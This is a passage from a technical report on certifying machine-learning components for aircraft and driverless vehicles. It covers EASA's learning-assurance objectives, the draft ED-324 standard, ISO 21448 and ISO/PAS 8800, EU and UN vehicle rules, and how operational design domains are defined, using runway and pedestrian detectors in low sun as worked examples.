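Before training starts, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets the requirements for learning (LM-02). These requirements include the type of model, the starting values of the weights, the performance expected on each data set, and how the error that training reduces relates to the measure in the safety assessment. This relationship matters because the average error over all images can fall while results on images taken at dusk get worse. The applicant also has to confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service.

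LM-03 concerns the software and computers used for training. If the applicant relies on them as part of its case, it has to qualify them, which means showing that they work correctly. Bezzecchi and colleagues say applicants should preferably rely on them as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. Similarly, EASA's view is that AI tools used in approved organisations may need no qualification if someone checks their output fully and independently. LM-04 calls for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform in service than in development.

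The training record (LM-05) contains error curves and the results on the validation set. If developers then remove weights or store them with fewer digits to make the network smaller, they assess the effect on its behaviour (LM-06). Under LM-07, they should balance bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a type of model is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the result changes when the training data change.

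Under LM-08, the applicant estimates bias and variance again for the chosen model. EASA suggests using the mean and statistical variance of the error on the training data. Both would be close to zero for a network that had memorised its training images, even though such a network can do badly on new ones. The LM-07 evaluation avoids this problem by using the validation set, so an assessor should give it more weight.

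### Checking the trained model

Developers now use the test set for the first time (LM-09) and pass the result back to the safety assessment. They also test the model against each requirement (LM-10). EASA warns that if developers change the data or the training after poor results, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one. An assessor should therefore ask how many models the developers have tried on the same test set.

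Two of the objectives concern stability. LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm. If a team trained the runway detector ten times from different random weights, the miss rates might range from 0.8 to 3 per cent, and an assessor who saw only the best result would not know about that spread. LM-12 covers the stability of the finished model, whose output should not change much when the input changes slightly, for example because of camera noise.

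Robustness (LM-13) covers harsher conditions such as snow and fog. The tests should include images from outside the intended domain and adversarial cases, which are designed to make the network fail. EASA considers mathematical proof a promising method here, but so far it seems to work only for the neighbourhood of individual inputs. After checking the generalisation bounds on the test set (LM-14), the applicant writes a description of the final model (LM-15) for the implementation team to work from.

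### Into the aircraft

The applicant sets requirements for the implementation, such as speed, memory and how far the installed model's outputs may differ from those of the trained one (IMP-01). It validates these requirements and the model description, and passes any derived requirements to the safety assessors (IMP-02 and IMP-03). It also lists every conversion of the model and the effects of each (IMP-04). After that, the existing software and hardware standards mostly apply (IMP-05).

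IMP-06 to IMP-10 cover checks that the model has kept its properties, including a second run of the test set. Under IMP-11, engineers test the component on the aircraft's computer and then within its subsystem, connected to representative sensors. An assessor compares these results with those of the trained model and looks for an explanation of each difference.

DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 cover a review of all the earlier verification work. Someone confirms that the test procedures were correct, that they covered every requirement, and that the team explained any discrepancies. This step was called "data verification" in 2020, then "independent data and learning verification", and is called "verification of verification" in Issue 02. Under DM-08, the applicant also reassesses the operational design domain, because training and testing may have revealed a condition that nobody listed.

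The performance results should cover every pair of domain parameters. Eight parameters divided into five ranges each give 28 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 700 combinations. Covering all eight parameters together would take 390,625 combinations. Testing the pairs is practical, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a wet runway, a low sun and a crosswind that turns the camera to one side.

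Throughout, the applicant keeps the data sets and the tools that processed them under version control (objective CM-01) and checks that its teams followed the plan (objective QA-01).

### Models from elsewhere

Many vision networks start from a model that someone else trained on a large collection of images. Before reusing one, the applicant compares its original purpose and operating conditions with the new ones (RU-01). An applicant that buys or downloads a complete model still builds its own test set and runs its own tests. It can rely on the supplier's documentation for training, stability of the learning algorithm and generalisation bounds. If that documentation is insufficient, EASA expects the applicant to meet those objectives itself, which will usually be impossible without the original data. Few public models are likely to come with sufficient documentation.

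EASA also expects the applicant to deactivate unused functions of the model (RU-03). In a program, this may mean blocking access to certain routines. In a neural network, the weights used to recognise boats may also be used to recognise runways, so there may be no separate part to deactivate. The applicant could suppress the output for boats, but the computation behind it would still run.

EASA makes testing easier for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate an existing calculation, like the one Collins Aerospace built for cruising altitudes. Developers can test them on computed data alone, because the original calculation can produce as many correct answers as they want. But they must document how accurate the original calculation is (SU-01) and what uncertainty the imitation adds (SU-02).

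### How AI level and criticality change the demands

EASA scales the objectives by AI level and by development assurance level (DAL). The AI level determines which objectives apply. Some apply to every system, and others only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B upwards, where people and the system share more of the work. The DAL determines whether the applicant must meet an objective with independent checking, must meet it without independent checking, or may choose whether to meet it. A higher AI level does not imply a higher DAL. For example, a Level 1A system that only displays information can still be safety-critical if pilots act on that information.

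For now, EASA accepts supervised learning only up to DAL C and unsupervised learning only at DAL D. The runway detector could qualify at DAL C if losing the cross-check had at most a major effect. If the aircraft relied on the detector alone to land, a wrong output could be catastrophic, and EASA would not accept the detector.

In conventional designs, engineers may develop an item to a lower assurance level if an independent item can compensate for its failure. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a learned component. Adding a conventional backup therefore does not seem to bring a more critical function within the limit.

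EASA accepts that an applicant may be unable to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability, because nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches its results. The applicant then decides whether the remaining risk needs an extra layer of protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provides it (SRM-02), for example with a monitor that switches to a conventional backup system. Extra protection is more likely to be needed at higher AI levels and higher criticality. It cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

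### The draft industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983, a delayed standard from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, could become the accepted means of compliance. It had not been published by early December 2026, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Reports with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by mid-2027.

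The draft treats the learned component as a "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE define this as a bounded set of one or more models, and the data processing needed to run them, that counts as a single entity for assurance. It may contain several items, such as a program that prepares the camera image and a chip that runs the network, or it may be only part of an item, such as a small network inside a larger program.

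According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the constituent needs its own layer between the system and the items that DO-178C and DO-254 cover because the installed model's behaviour may depend on several items. Engineers therefore cannot verify item by item whether it still behaves like the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this layer to the one DO-297 added for computers that run many aircraft functions at once.

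The committee holds that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepted levels of error. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means staying within the permitted error. A detector that misses 1 per cent of runways, as its requirement allows, would then be correct software, and its safety would depend on whether 1 per cent was the right limit.

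### The limits of the first issue

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to DAL C. If the safety assessment requires a stricter level, an applicant cannot use it. Security and human factors are also outside its scope, and EUROCAE plans separate reports on them.

These limits exclude much of what manufacturers hope to gain. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for such manufacturers, want helicopters that detect unexpected obstacles and automatically recalculate a safe path. If the crew depended on that function in poor visibility, a failure could well be hazardous, which would mean DAL B. The committee says that the limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and that excluding learning in service reduces the risk further. It has not agreed on any guidance for DAL A or B. EASA gives similar reasons for its own limit, citing little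 operational experience and the lack, so far, of accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives. The caution seems justified given the flaw in LM-08 and the weak condition on test data, although it also delays the experience that could justify relaxing the limits.

The draft and Issue 02 do not match completely. Ground-based air traffic systems use their own scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), and EASA's table places SWAL 2 in the same column as DAL C. The draft covers both, but EASA accepts only DAL C, so a ground system at SWAL 2 could follow the standard and still be ineligible. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry is that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. EASA also insists that the standard keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems.

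### The FAA and NASA

The FAA starts with individual projects and leaves general standards for later. Its 2024 roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and separates "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of the deployed model and show that the model meets them: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, level of confidence in the output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the underlying data. The FAA's focus on the product has some merit, since a team can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor detector. But without the process records, an assessor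 could not tell whether the team had tuned the detector to its test set. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to prepare for whichever authority's demands are stricter.

NASA contributes research but sets no requirements for applicants, because it does not certify civil aircraft. Its researchers helped develop the "overarching properties", three conditions for approving a component regardless of how it was made. The makers must define the intended behaviour correctly and completely, the component must behave as defined, and anything in it that the definition doesn't cover must have no unacceptable effect. These conditions suit learned components because they prescribe no process, but nobody can define the intended behaviour of a runway detector completely, as the first condition requires.

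## What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

Nobody can completely define what a pedestrian detector should do either. Under ISO 21448, engineers therefore specify the function as well as they can, look for situations in which it could cause harm, change the design or the specification, and look again. ISO calls a circumstance that sets off such harm a triggering condition. A familiar example is a pedestrian crossing in front of a low sun, which turns much of the camera image white and leaves the pedestrian as a thin dark shape at best.

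### Low sun in the ISO 21448 cycle

ISO gives each step of the cycle its own clause, which ends with a list of work products. The table uses illustrative entries to show how these work products could cover low sun for an automatic emergency brake.

| Clause | Step | What the documents then contain about low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and the design | Speeds at which the car brakes for pedestrians; the camera's brightness range, its mounting and the glass in front of it |
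| 6 | Identify and evaluate hazards | "Does not brake for a crossing pedestrian at 50 km/h", with the severity, the chance that somebody prevents the accident, and the acceptance criterion |
| 7 | Find functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | "Sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 15 degrees of the camera's axis", with an estimate of how the car responds |
| 8 | Change the function | Decision to add a radar, the reasons, and a revised specification |
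| 9 | Plan verification and validation | The choice of tests, their number, and why they are enough |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Results of runs towards a dummy with the sun behind it, and the remaining risk |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Results of long drives in ordinary traffic, including a new finding that a wet road reflects the sun into the camera |
| 12 | Decide on release | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a recommendation |
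| 13 | Watch the field | Reports of late braking by sun position, and the manufacturer's response to each |

The glass appears in the first row because ISO mentions that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter for a camera. Dirt or scratches on the glass scatter sunlight across the whole image. Engineers can use the exact angles in Clause 7 to pick out recordings and plan test runs, which they could not do with an entry like "poor light".

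In Clause 6, engineers judge how severe an accident would be and whether anyone could prevent it. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of a quarter of a second. It stops within

13.9 × 0.25 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19.6 metres.

If glare delays detection by another half second, the car hits a pedestrian at that distance at about 33 km/h.

An emergency braking system that misses a pedestrian is no worse than having no system only if drivers pay as much attention with it as without it. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and some drivers will probably look at their phones because they trust the brake. Low sun also weakens the usual assumption that the driver can step in, because it dazzles the driver and the camera at the same time.

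Engineers then set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk they consider tolerable. If the car's response to low sun does not meet it, they turn to the measures in Clause 8. ISO groups these into changes to the system, restrictions on the function, handing control to the driver, and measures against misuse. Handing over control would not help much, since the driver would be dazzled. The manufacturer could restrict the function by switching the emergency brake off in low sun. Missing a pedestrian would then no longer count as a functional insufficiency, but the pedestrian would be no safer. An assessor should look closely at any hazard dropped from the documents because the function was redefined.

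Changing the system looks better. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of low sun once in 1,000 hours of driving and the camera misses one in 50 of these pedestrians, or one in 50,000 hours. Adding a radar that detects nine in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses would reduce this to one in 500,000 hours. This assumes that glare does not affect the radar, which is plausible because radar does not use visible light. But radar has difficulty detecting people standing next to parked cars, so the team should record the assumption and test it.

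The average also hides who bears the risk. Someone who drives east to work on winter mornings meets low sun far more often than the average driver, and people who cross the road along that route share the added risk. The fleet as a whole could meet its criterion while these people face several times the average risk.

For known scenarios, ISO 21448 separates tests of sensing, planning and actuation from tests of the integrated system. In the low-sun case, engineers can test the camera and network against glare, feed the planning software a late detection to see whether it still brakes, and measure how quickly the brakes respond. They then drive the whole car towards a dummy at sunset. Only this final test shows whether the parts work together, but the separate tests help engineers locate a problem.

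### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous scenarios, area 3 unknown hazardous scenarios, and area 4 unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

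Low sun starts in area 3 if nobody on the team has considered it. It moves to area 2 when someone describes it as a triggering condition, and to area 1 when the redesigned car passes its tests. A reviewer can follow the work on area 2 in the documents, since each known hazardous scenario has an entry, a measure and a test result. The number of entries is a poor measure of progress, because a team that searches well will keep adding them and a lack of new ones may mean that nobody is looking.

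Area 3 has no such list. The team can only record its search: how far it drove, on which roads and in what weather, how it varied its simulations, and when it found each new hazardous scenario. If the team found nothing new in the last third of the driving, probably little is left to find on those roads in that season. A test drive in June between ten and four would include almost no low sun, however long it lasted. Engineers also use the acceptance criterion to set a validation target, which is a measurable amount of testing or level of performance that would show that the car meets the criterion.

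Scenarios can move between areas more easily when a component is learned. If a team retrains its network with thousands of low-sun images, all the weights may change, and the network may get worse at finding people at night. A night scenario that had reached area 1 would then return to area 2, even though no one had changed the code for night driving. The team should therefore repeat its tests of all known scenarios after every retraining, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

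### What ISO 21448 leaves open about data

Most of the guidance in ISO 21448 applies to any complex sensor system. Machine learning has its own subsection, Annex D.2, titled "Implications for Machine Learning" according to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023). The whole of Annex D is about 20 pages long and also covers other subjects, such as communication between vehicles. It is an informative annex, so it contains guidance but no requirements.

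The largest gap is in the guidance on data. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) notes that ISO 21448 requires the data for training, testing and validation to be good approximations of the real world but offers no practical guidance on collecting them. If 1 per cent of pedestrian crossings happen in front of a low sun, a representative sample of 10,000 crossings contains about 100 such cases. That may be too few to train on and is certainly too few to measure a rare error. Adding more low-sun images improves the training data, but the data set then no longer has the proportions of the real world.

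Sahu and Carlan propose their own procedure for test data. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and light the images cover, and add images until the measure reaches a target. They then check whether the component does worse on the new images, and can use the result to decide which to keep. Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and another that marks railway tracks. Measured performance fell in both cases, which they take as a sign that the new images had exposed weaknesses.

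This probably finds weaknesses, but the drop in the network's score is weak evidence for the procedure, because the score has to drop if engineers keep the images on which the network fails. The result also depends on which measures they choose, and Sahu and Carlan say developers tend to use those for which they already have tools or expertise.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. It leaves hazard analysis to those two standards.

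ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements because the uses of AI differ widely and the technology changes fast. Each project has to make its own case for why its AI is safe enough. This lets a manufacturer fit the evidence to the component, but two manufacturers with the same detector could choose quite different evidence and both claim to have followed ISO/PAS 8800.

Clause 7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers managing the work, including the repeated cycles of AI development. Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, a structured chain of reasoning from evidence to a safety claim. The team must state the context in which the argument holds, sort its evidence into categories, and explain how numerical targets and qualitative reasons support each other. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on such an argument.

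ISO's August 2024 draft includes an example with "assurance claim points", places where the team justifies a single assumption, inference or piece of evidence. For low sun, one of these points could cover the assumption that a detector that finds a dummy will also find a person. This assumption should have its own justification because a dummy on a rail moves differently from a person and may stand out more clearly against the light.

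#### Safety requirements for the AI

Clause 9 covers the requirements for the AI itself. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by Mickle and Nelson for a software vendor, lists its objectives. The team specifies a complete and consistent set of requirements, refines them as it learns from testing, and states the limits of the AI over its input space. The input space is the range of inputs the AI may receive, and is similar to an operational design domain (ODD). The team also has to trace each requirement to its source, such as a scenario or a safety analysis, and show how the requirement addresses that source.

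Mickle and Nelson give an example for a pedestrian detector. The original requirement is that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row stays below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The input space may be too complex for anyone to calculate this probability, so the team replaces the requirement with two others. The network must not miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row in 10⁸ hours of driving, and the team must show that its data contain enough different types of pedestrians.

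The first of these would take a single car more than 11,000 years, so test driving alone cannot show it. The low-sun case also reveals a problem with counting misses in a row. If a detector missed one frame in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would miss two given frames in a row about once in a million times. But low sun affects every frame for as long as the pedestrian stands in front of it, so the second miss is likely to follow the first. The diversity requirement should therefore cover light as well as types of pedestrians. A more useful refinement might be that the detector finds a pedestrian within 40 metres in at least 99 of 100 crossings with the sun inside the angles from Clause 7 of ISO 21448. (These numbers are illustrative.)

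Mickle and Nelson also list considerations that are easy to forget, such as defaced stop signs and the side effects of privacy law. For example, a team that blurs faces in its European recordings to protect privacy may train a network on data with almost no unblurred faces.

Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures, which includes the use of radar as an independent second source. An annex to the draft also discusses training a small network that fits on the car's computer to imitate a large one. The team then analyses the differences between the two. If the small network is worse at finding faint shapes, low sun is one of the first conditions in which this would show.

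#### Data, tests and safety analysis

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, on data, goes furthest beyond ISO 21448. It sets out a data set life cycle that covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The safety analysis treats the data set like a component that can have defects. According to Mickle and Nelson, the team identifies the data set's insufficiencies, their causes and their consequences for the car, then chooses countermeasures and ways to measure whether they work.

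Such an analysis might find that the recording crews never started before 9 a.m., which would explain a lack of low-sun images. It might also find that the labels are defective. The people who label the images work with the same white glare as the network, so they may miss the same pedestrians, and the test would not reveal the network's misses. One remedy is to label these images using data from a laser scanner that was on the recording car.

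The data requirements must trace to the safety requirements for the AI, and the team must be able to update the data requirements when someone discovers a new scenario. The wet road that reflects the sun would therefore lead to a new data requirement and new recordings. This answers part of Sahu and Carlan's complaint by giving the team a procedure for working out what to collect, though the team still has to decide for itself how many images are enough.

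Clause 12 covers testing the AI component, integrating it into a larger system, and choosing between virtual and physical tests. For low sun, simulation lets a team place the sun anywhere and repeat the crossing thousands of times, but a rendered sun may lack the flare and saturated pixels that a real lens and sensor produce. Before relying on simulated tests, the team should show that the detector makes similar errors on simulated and real images of the same crossings.

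Under Clause 13, engineers use test results and other techniques to find out why the AI fails. Mickle and Nelson describe three causes of functional insufficiencies: data, design and requirements. Suppose the detector misses 30 pedestrians in low sun. If a person can find them in the raw camera images, more training images or a different network may help. If nobody can find them because the pixels are completely white, training won't help, and the team needs a better camera or another sensor. If the requirements never mentioned low sun, the team has to correct the requirements first.

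#### Operation and tools

In Clause 14, ISO asks manufacturers to collect field data after release, re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, and plan for retraining, revalidation and reapproval. For example, if a car braked late at sunset in one city, the manufacturer would have a reason to reopen the low-sun entry, even if all the original tests had passed.

Clause 15 deals with confidence in the software frameworks and tools that developers use, and EASA's objective LM-03 has the same purpose. An ordinary error in these tools could be very hard to see. For example, if a conversion program cuts off the brightest values before training but the car's own software keeps them, the network will receive images in low sun that are unlike any it was trained on.

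### EU rules for driverless vehicles

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, but the law increasingly requires the kind of documents they call for. In an ordinary car, an emergency brake that uses a pedestrian detector falls under the UN braking regulation. If the manufacturer puts the same detector into a driverless shuttle, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

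*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. The amendment lets manufacturers get approval for self-parking systems without a limit on the number of vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

The 2022 rules include a concept similar to SOTIF called "operational safety", which the Commission defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, disturbances such as fog or sunlight, and foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that has followed ISO 21448 will already have much of the material it needs to show this. The rules also require manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, as ISO 21448 does. The Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but a manufacturer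 may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

The manufacturer sets the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise the ODD's limits, anticipate leaving it, and stop safely when it reaches a boundary. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity. The direction of the sun is not on the list, although the Commission gives low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario. A light sensor alone cannot detect whether the sun is in the camera's view, but the shuttle can calculate this from the time, its position and its heading.

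The manufacturer can then include low sun in the ODD or exclude it. If low sun is included, the shuttle has to cope with every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario that it causes. If it is excluded, the shuttle has to stop before it turns into the sun. On a street that runs east to west, this could mean stopping every clear evening, with passengers on board and traffic behind. Excluding low sun is therefore probably impractical for a shuttle with a timetable.

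The Commission also sets minimum scenarios. At 50 km/h, the shuttle has to avoid a pedestrian who steps into its lane more than 1.41 seconds ahead of it, "independently of environmental conditions". The shuttle travels 19.6 metres in that time, which equals the stopping distance calculated above because the Commission assumes the same braking and delay. A detector delayed half a second by glare would therefore fail. The requirement applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A manufacturer might argue that a person in front of the sun was not visible to the camera, but this would defeat the purpose of the phrase about environmental conditions.

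The approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's safety argument through spot checks and tests, and checks that the manufacturer works as its documents describe. The manufacturer must report its validation results and their uncertainty. After approval, it remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's lifetime.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that they would take effect in January 2027. But according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the UN Regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement objected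 within six months, so it was still a draft in early December 2026.

There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for places with type approval, such as the EU and Japan, and binds those that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country in this group is expected to start adding the text to its own rules. A country that finds it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

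The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, and must monitor its vehicles in service and report significant events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), and says they should use what they learn in service to refine the hazards they have identified. The operation clauses of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 contain much the same requirements.

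In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on tests with a pass mark. This suits learned components, since a detector can pass any short list of tests and still fail in low sun. But it makes approval depend heavily on the skill of the people who read the safety case. The drafting group is preparing guidance to help them. A May draft covers the safety case and the credibility of simulations, among other subjects, without adding obligations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

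### Comparison with EASA

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for faults by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO 21448 has no such scale for functional insufficiencies.

| | EASA, for learned components | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | EU rules for driverless vehicles | Draft UN Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | EASA, before it issues a certificate | The manufacturer, and outside assessors if it or a customer wants them | A national approval authority or its technical service | The authority that grants the approval |
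| What is mandatory | The certification specifications; the concept paper's objectives only as agreed for a project | Nothing by law; a company that claims conformity has to meet the requirements | Performance requirements, minimum scenarios, safety documents and in-service reporting | Safety management system, safety case and in-service reporting |
| What is graded by risk | The rigour of the objectives, by development assurance level (DAL); the AI level decides which ones apply | Measures against faults, by ASIL; for functional insufficiencies, the manufacturer's acceptance criteria guide the effort | No grades; the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria, with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a guide | One benchmark, a competent and careful human driver |

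The Commission's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the 10⁻⁹ that EASA allows for a catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane measure different things, so the hundredfold gap doesn't show that the Commission is more lenient. EASA's figure applies to each kind of failure separately, and one such failure can kill everyone on board. The Commission's figure is a total for the driving system, so the death of a pedestrian whom the system failed to detect in low sun counts the same as a death caused by a broken brake line.

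The largest practical difference is that EASA limits supervised learning to DAL C. The EU vehicle rules set no comparable limit, so a manufacturer can get approval for a shuttle in which a learned detector's mistake could kill someone. Some of this difference is justified because a shuttle, unlike an aircraft on approach, can stop when its detections are uncertain. But stopping helps only if the shuttle detects the problem, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in front of the sun may report an empty road with high confidence.

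## Defining the intended domain and showing that the data cover it

A learned component's test results apply only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it should work as intended. The definition must be precise enough for someone who didn't write it to decide whether any image falls within the ODD, and to find which conditions are missing from a set of a million images. Writing the definition mostly takes careful work by experts, but showing that the data cover the ODD is much harder, because the number of combinations of conditions soon exceeds the number of images in any collection.

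### How experts write an ODD

The concept of an operational design domain began in the car industry, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), which laid some of the groundwork for the draft aviation standard ED-324. Carmakers have a standard table format for it, ISO 34503. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, adapted this approach for aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

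The experts start with a taxonomy, an ordered list of everything in the surroundings that could affect the system. Its main groups are scenery (whatever stays in place), environmental conditions such as weather and radio links, and dynamic elements, which are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. To avoid omissions, the experts can go through the surroundings layer by layer. One model for cars has six layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Experts working on a runway detector might think of closed runways when they consider temporary changes.

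Each parameter then gets a range, marked as included or excluded. A runway detector's table might include visibility above 5 km and exclude snow on the runway. By convention, an included range applies in combination with every other included range. A team that includes visibility down to 5 km, wet runways and the sun at any height is therefore promising that the detector will find a wet runway in haze against a low sun.

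Experts also have to write down how the parameters depend on each other, or the team may spend months looking for data that cannot exist. For example, an aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed and altitude at which it can fly. An airliner can fly at 12,000 metres or at 130 knots, but not both at once, because the air at that altitude is too thin to support it at that speed. EASA calls such a combination an infeasible corner case. (A corner case has rare or extreme values for several parameters at once, while an edge case has one for a single parameter.)

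Some parameters have no natural scale. EASA gives the background of an image as an example, since nobody can list all possible backgrounds. A team can sort airports into "city", "forest" and "coast", but images of two coastal airports may be quite different inputs to a network.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

EASA uses two terms where carmakers use one: "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system, and "ODD" only for those of the learned component. In the EU rules for driverless shuttles, the ODD describes the conditions for the whole vehicle.

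The component needs its own domain because its input is an image, which can be altered in many ways between the runway and the network. The table uses illustrative values to show how a team might translate the operational domain of a runway detector into a component domain.

| Operational domain of the system | ODD of the learned component | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 km of the runway | Runway at least 30 pixels wide | A distance became a size in the image |
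| Daylight | Average brightness from 40 to 220 on a scale of 0 to 255 | A word became a measurable range |
| Visibility above 5 km | Visibility above 4 km | The range is wider |
| Turbulence up to moderate | Blur up to 4 pixels | The effect on the image replaced its cause |
| Not listed | Water drops on up to 2 per cent of the lens cover | The parameter is new |

The first row is calculated for a runway 45 metres wide and a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. At 3 km, the runway is 2,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 30 pixels wide in the image. But a small airfield's runway may be only 23 metres wide, or about 15 pixels at the same distance. The detector could fail on that runway even though the pilots are within the permitted 3 km. The team learns from the conversion that runway width belongs in the operational domain too.

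Blur from camera vibration is one of EASA's own examples of a parameter that the component's domain may need in addition. Suppose vibration turns the camera at 10 degrees (0.175 radians) per second and the shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds. The image then smears by

2,000 × 0.175 × 0.01 = 3.5 pixels.

In bright sun, a 2-millisecond exposure might be enough, and the smear would be only 0.7 pixels. The worst blur therefore comes in dim light. A team that tests dim images and blurred images separately will miss the combination, which pilots will meet at dusk.

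The component's ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, for instance because the network performs too poorly in haze. The system then has to work without the component in haze, or the applicant has to exclude haze from the operational domain. In exceptional cases, EASA also accepts a wider range for the component if this improves its performance. In the visibility row, for example, the network trains on images from slightly beyond the limit, so that 5 km is no longer at the edge of its training data.

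### Deriving a component's ODD step by step

Werner and colleagues derive the component's ODD from documents about the whole system, so a reviewer can trace each parameter to its source. They start with the concept of operations and the operational domain, then break the system down into functions and identify those that a learned component performs. For each such component, they keep the parameters of the operational domain that matter for its function. Some are ranges of physical quantities, such as vertical speed. Others, such as flight rules, matter because they influence how aircraft behave and therefore what the data look like.

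Next, the engineers convert the parameters into the form the component receives, add the characteristics of the sensors, look for concepts specific to the task, and search standards and existing datasets for anything they missed. Two extra columns in the table record which sensor measures each parameter and how its values are distributed. Experts then check the result.

A 2025 preprint of the same title uses pyCASX, a research system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, as a worked example. Systems of this kind look up their advice in precomputed tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so pyCASX compresses the tables with neural networks, one for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones. For the vertical network, the engineers replaced absolute altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, since only the difference matters for a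 collision. They ended up with 16 parameters, none of which concerned the weather: three for scenery, eleven for dynamic elements, and two for influences from other parts of the system.

The DLR team considers this ODD more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. The detail helps a reviewer, but it does not show that the list is complete, and some of the values are doubtful. The engineers correctly included the pilot's response time as a parameter but, like earlier researchers, set it to zero, although real pilots need several seconds to react. This assumption is in the table, where a reviewer can find it and object. The engineers also assumed that GPS positions contain no error.

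The distribution column has a more serious problem. The engineers leave it empty, except for constants, until they have collected the data. If they then fill it in from the same data, the two will match perfectly, and a check of whether the data are representative cannot fail. The expected distribution should come from another source, such as radar records of ordinary traffic.

### Tying the data to the ODD

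Once the ODD is defined, the team can plan its recordings. EASA asks for requirements on the accuracy, resolution, labelling and integrity of the data for each parameter. For example, a team might require the visibility recorded with each image to be accurate to within 200 metres. If it could be off by a kilometre, the team couldn't tell whether an image marked "5.2 km" shows a permitted condition.

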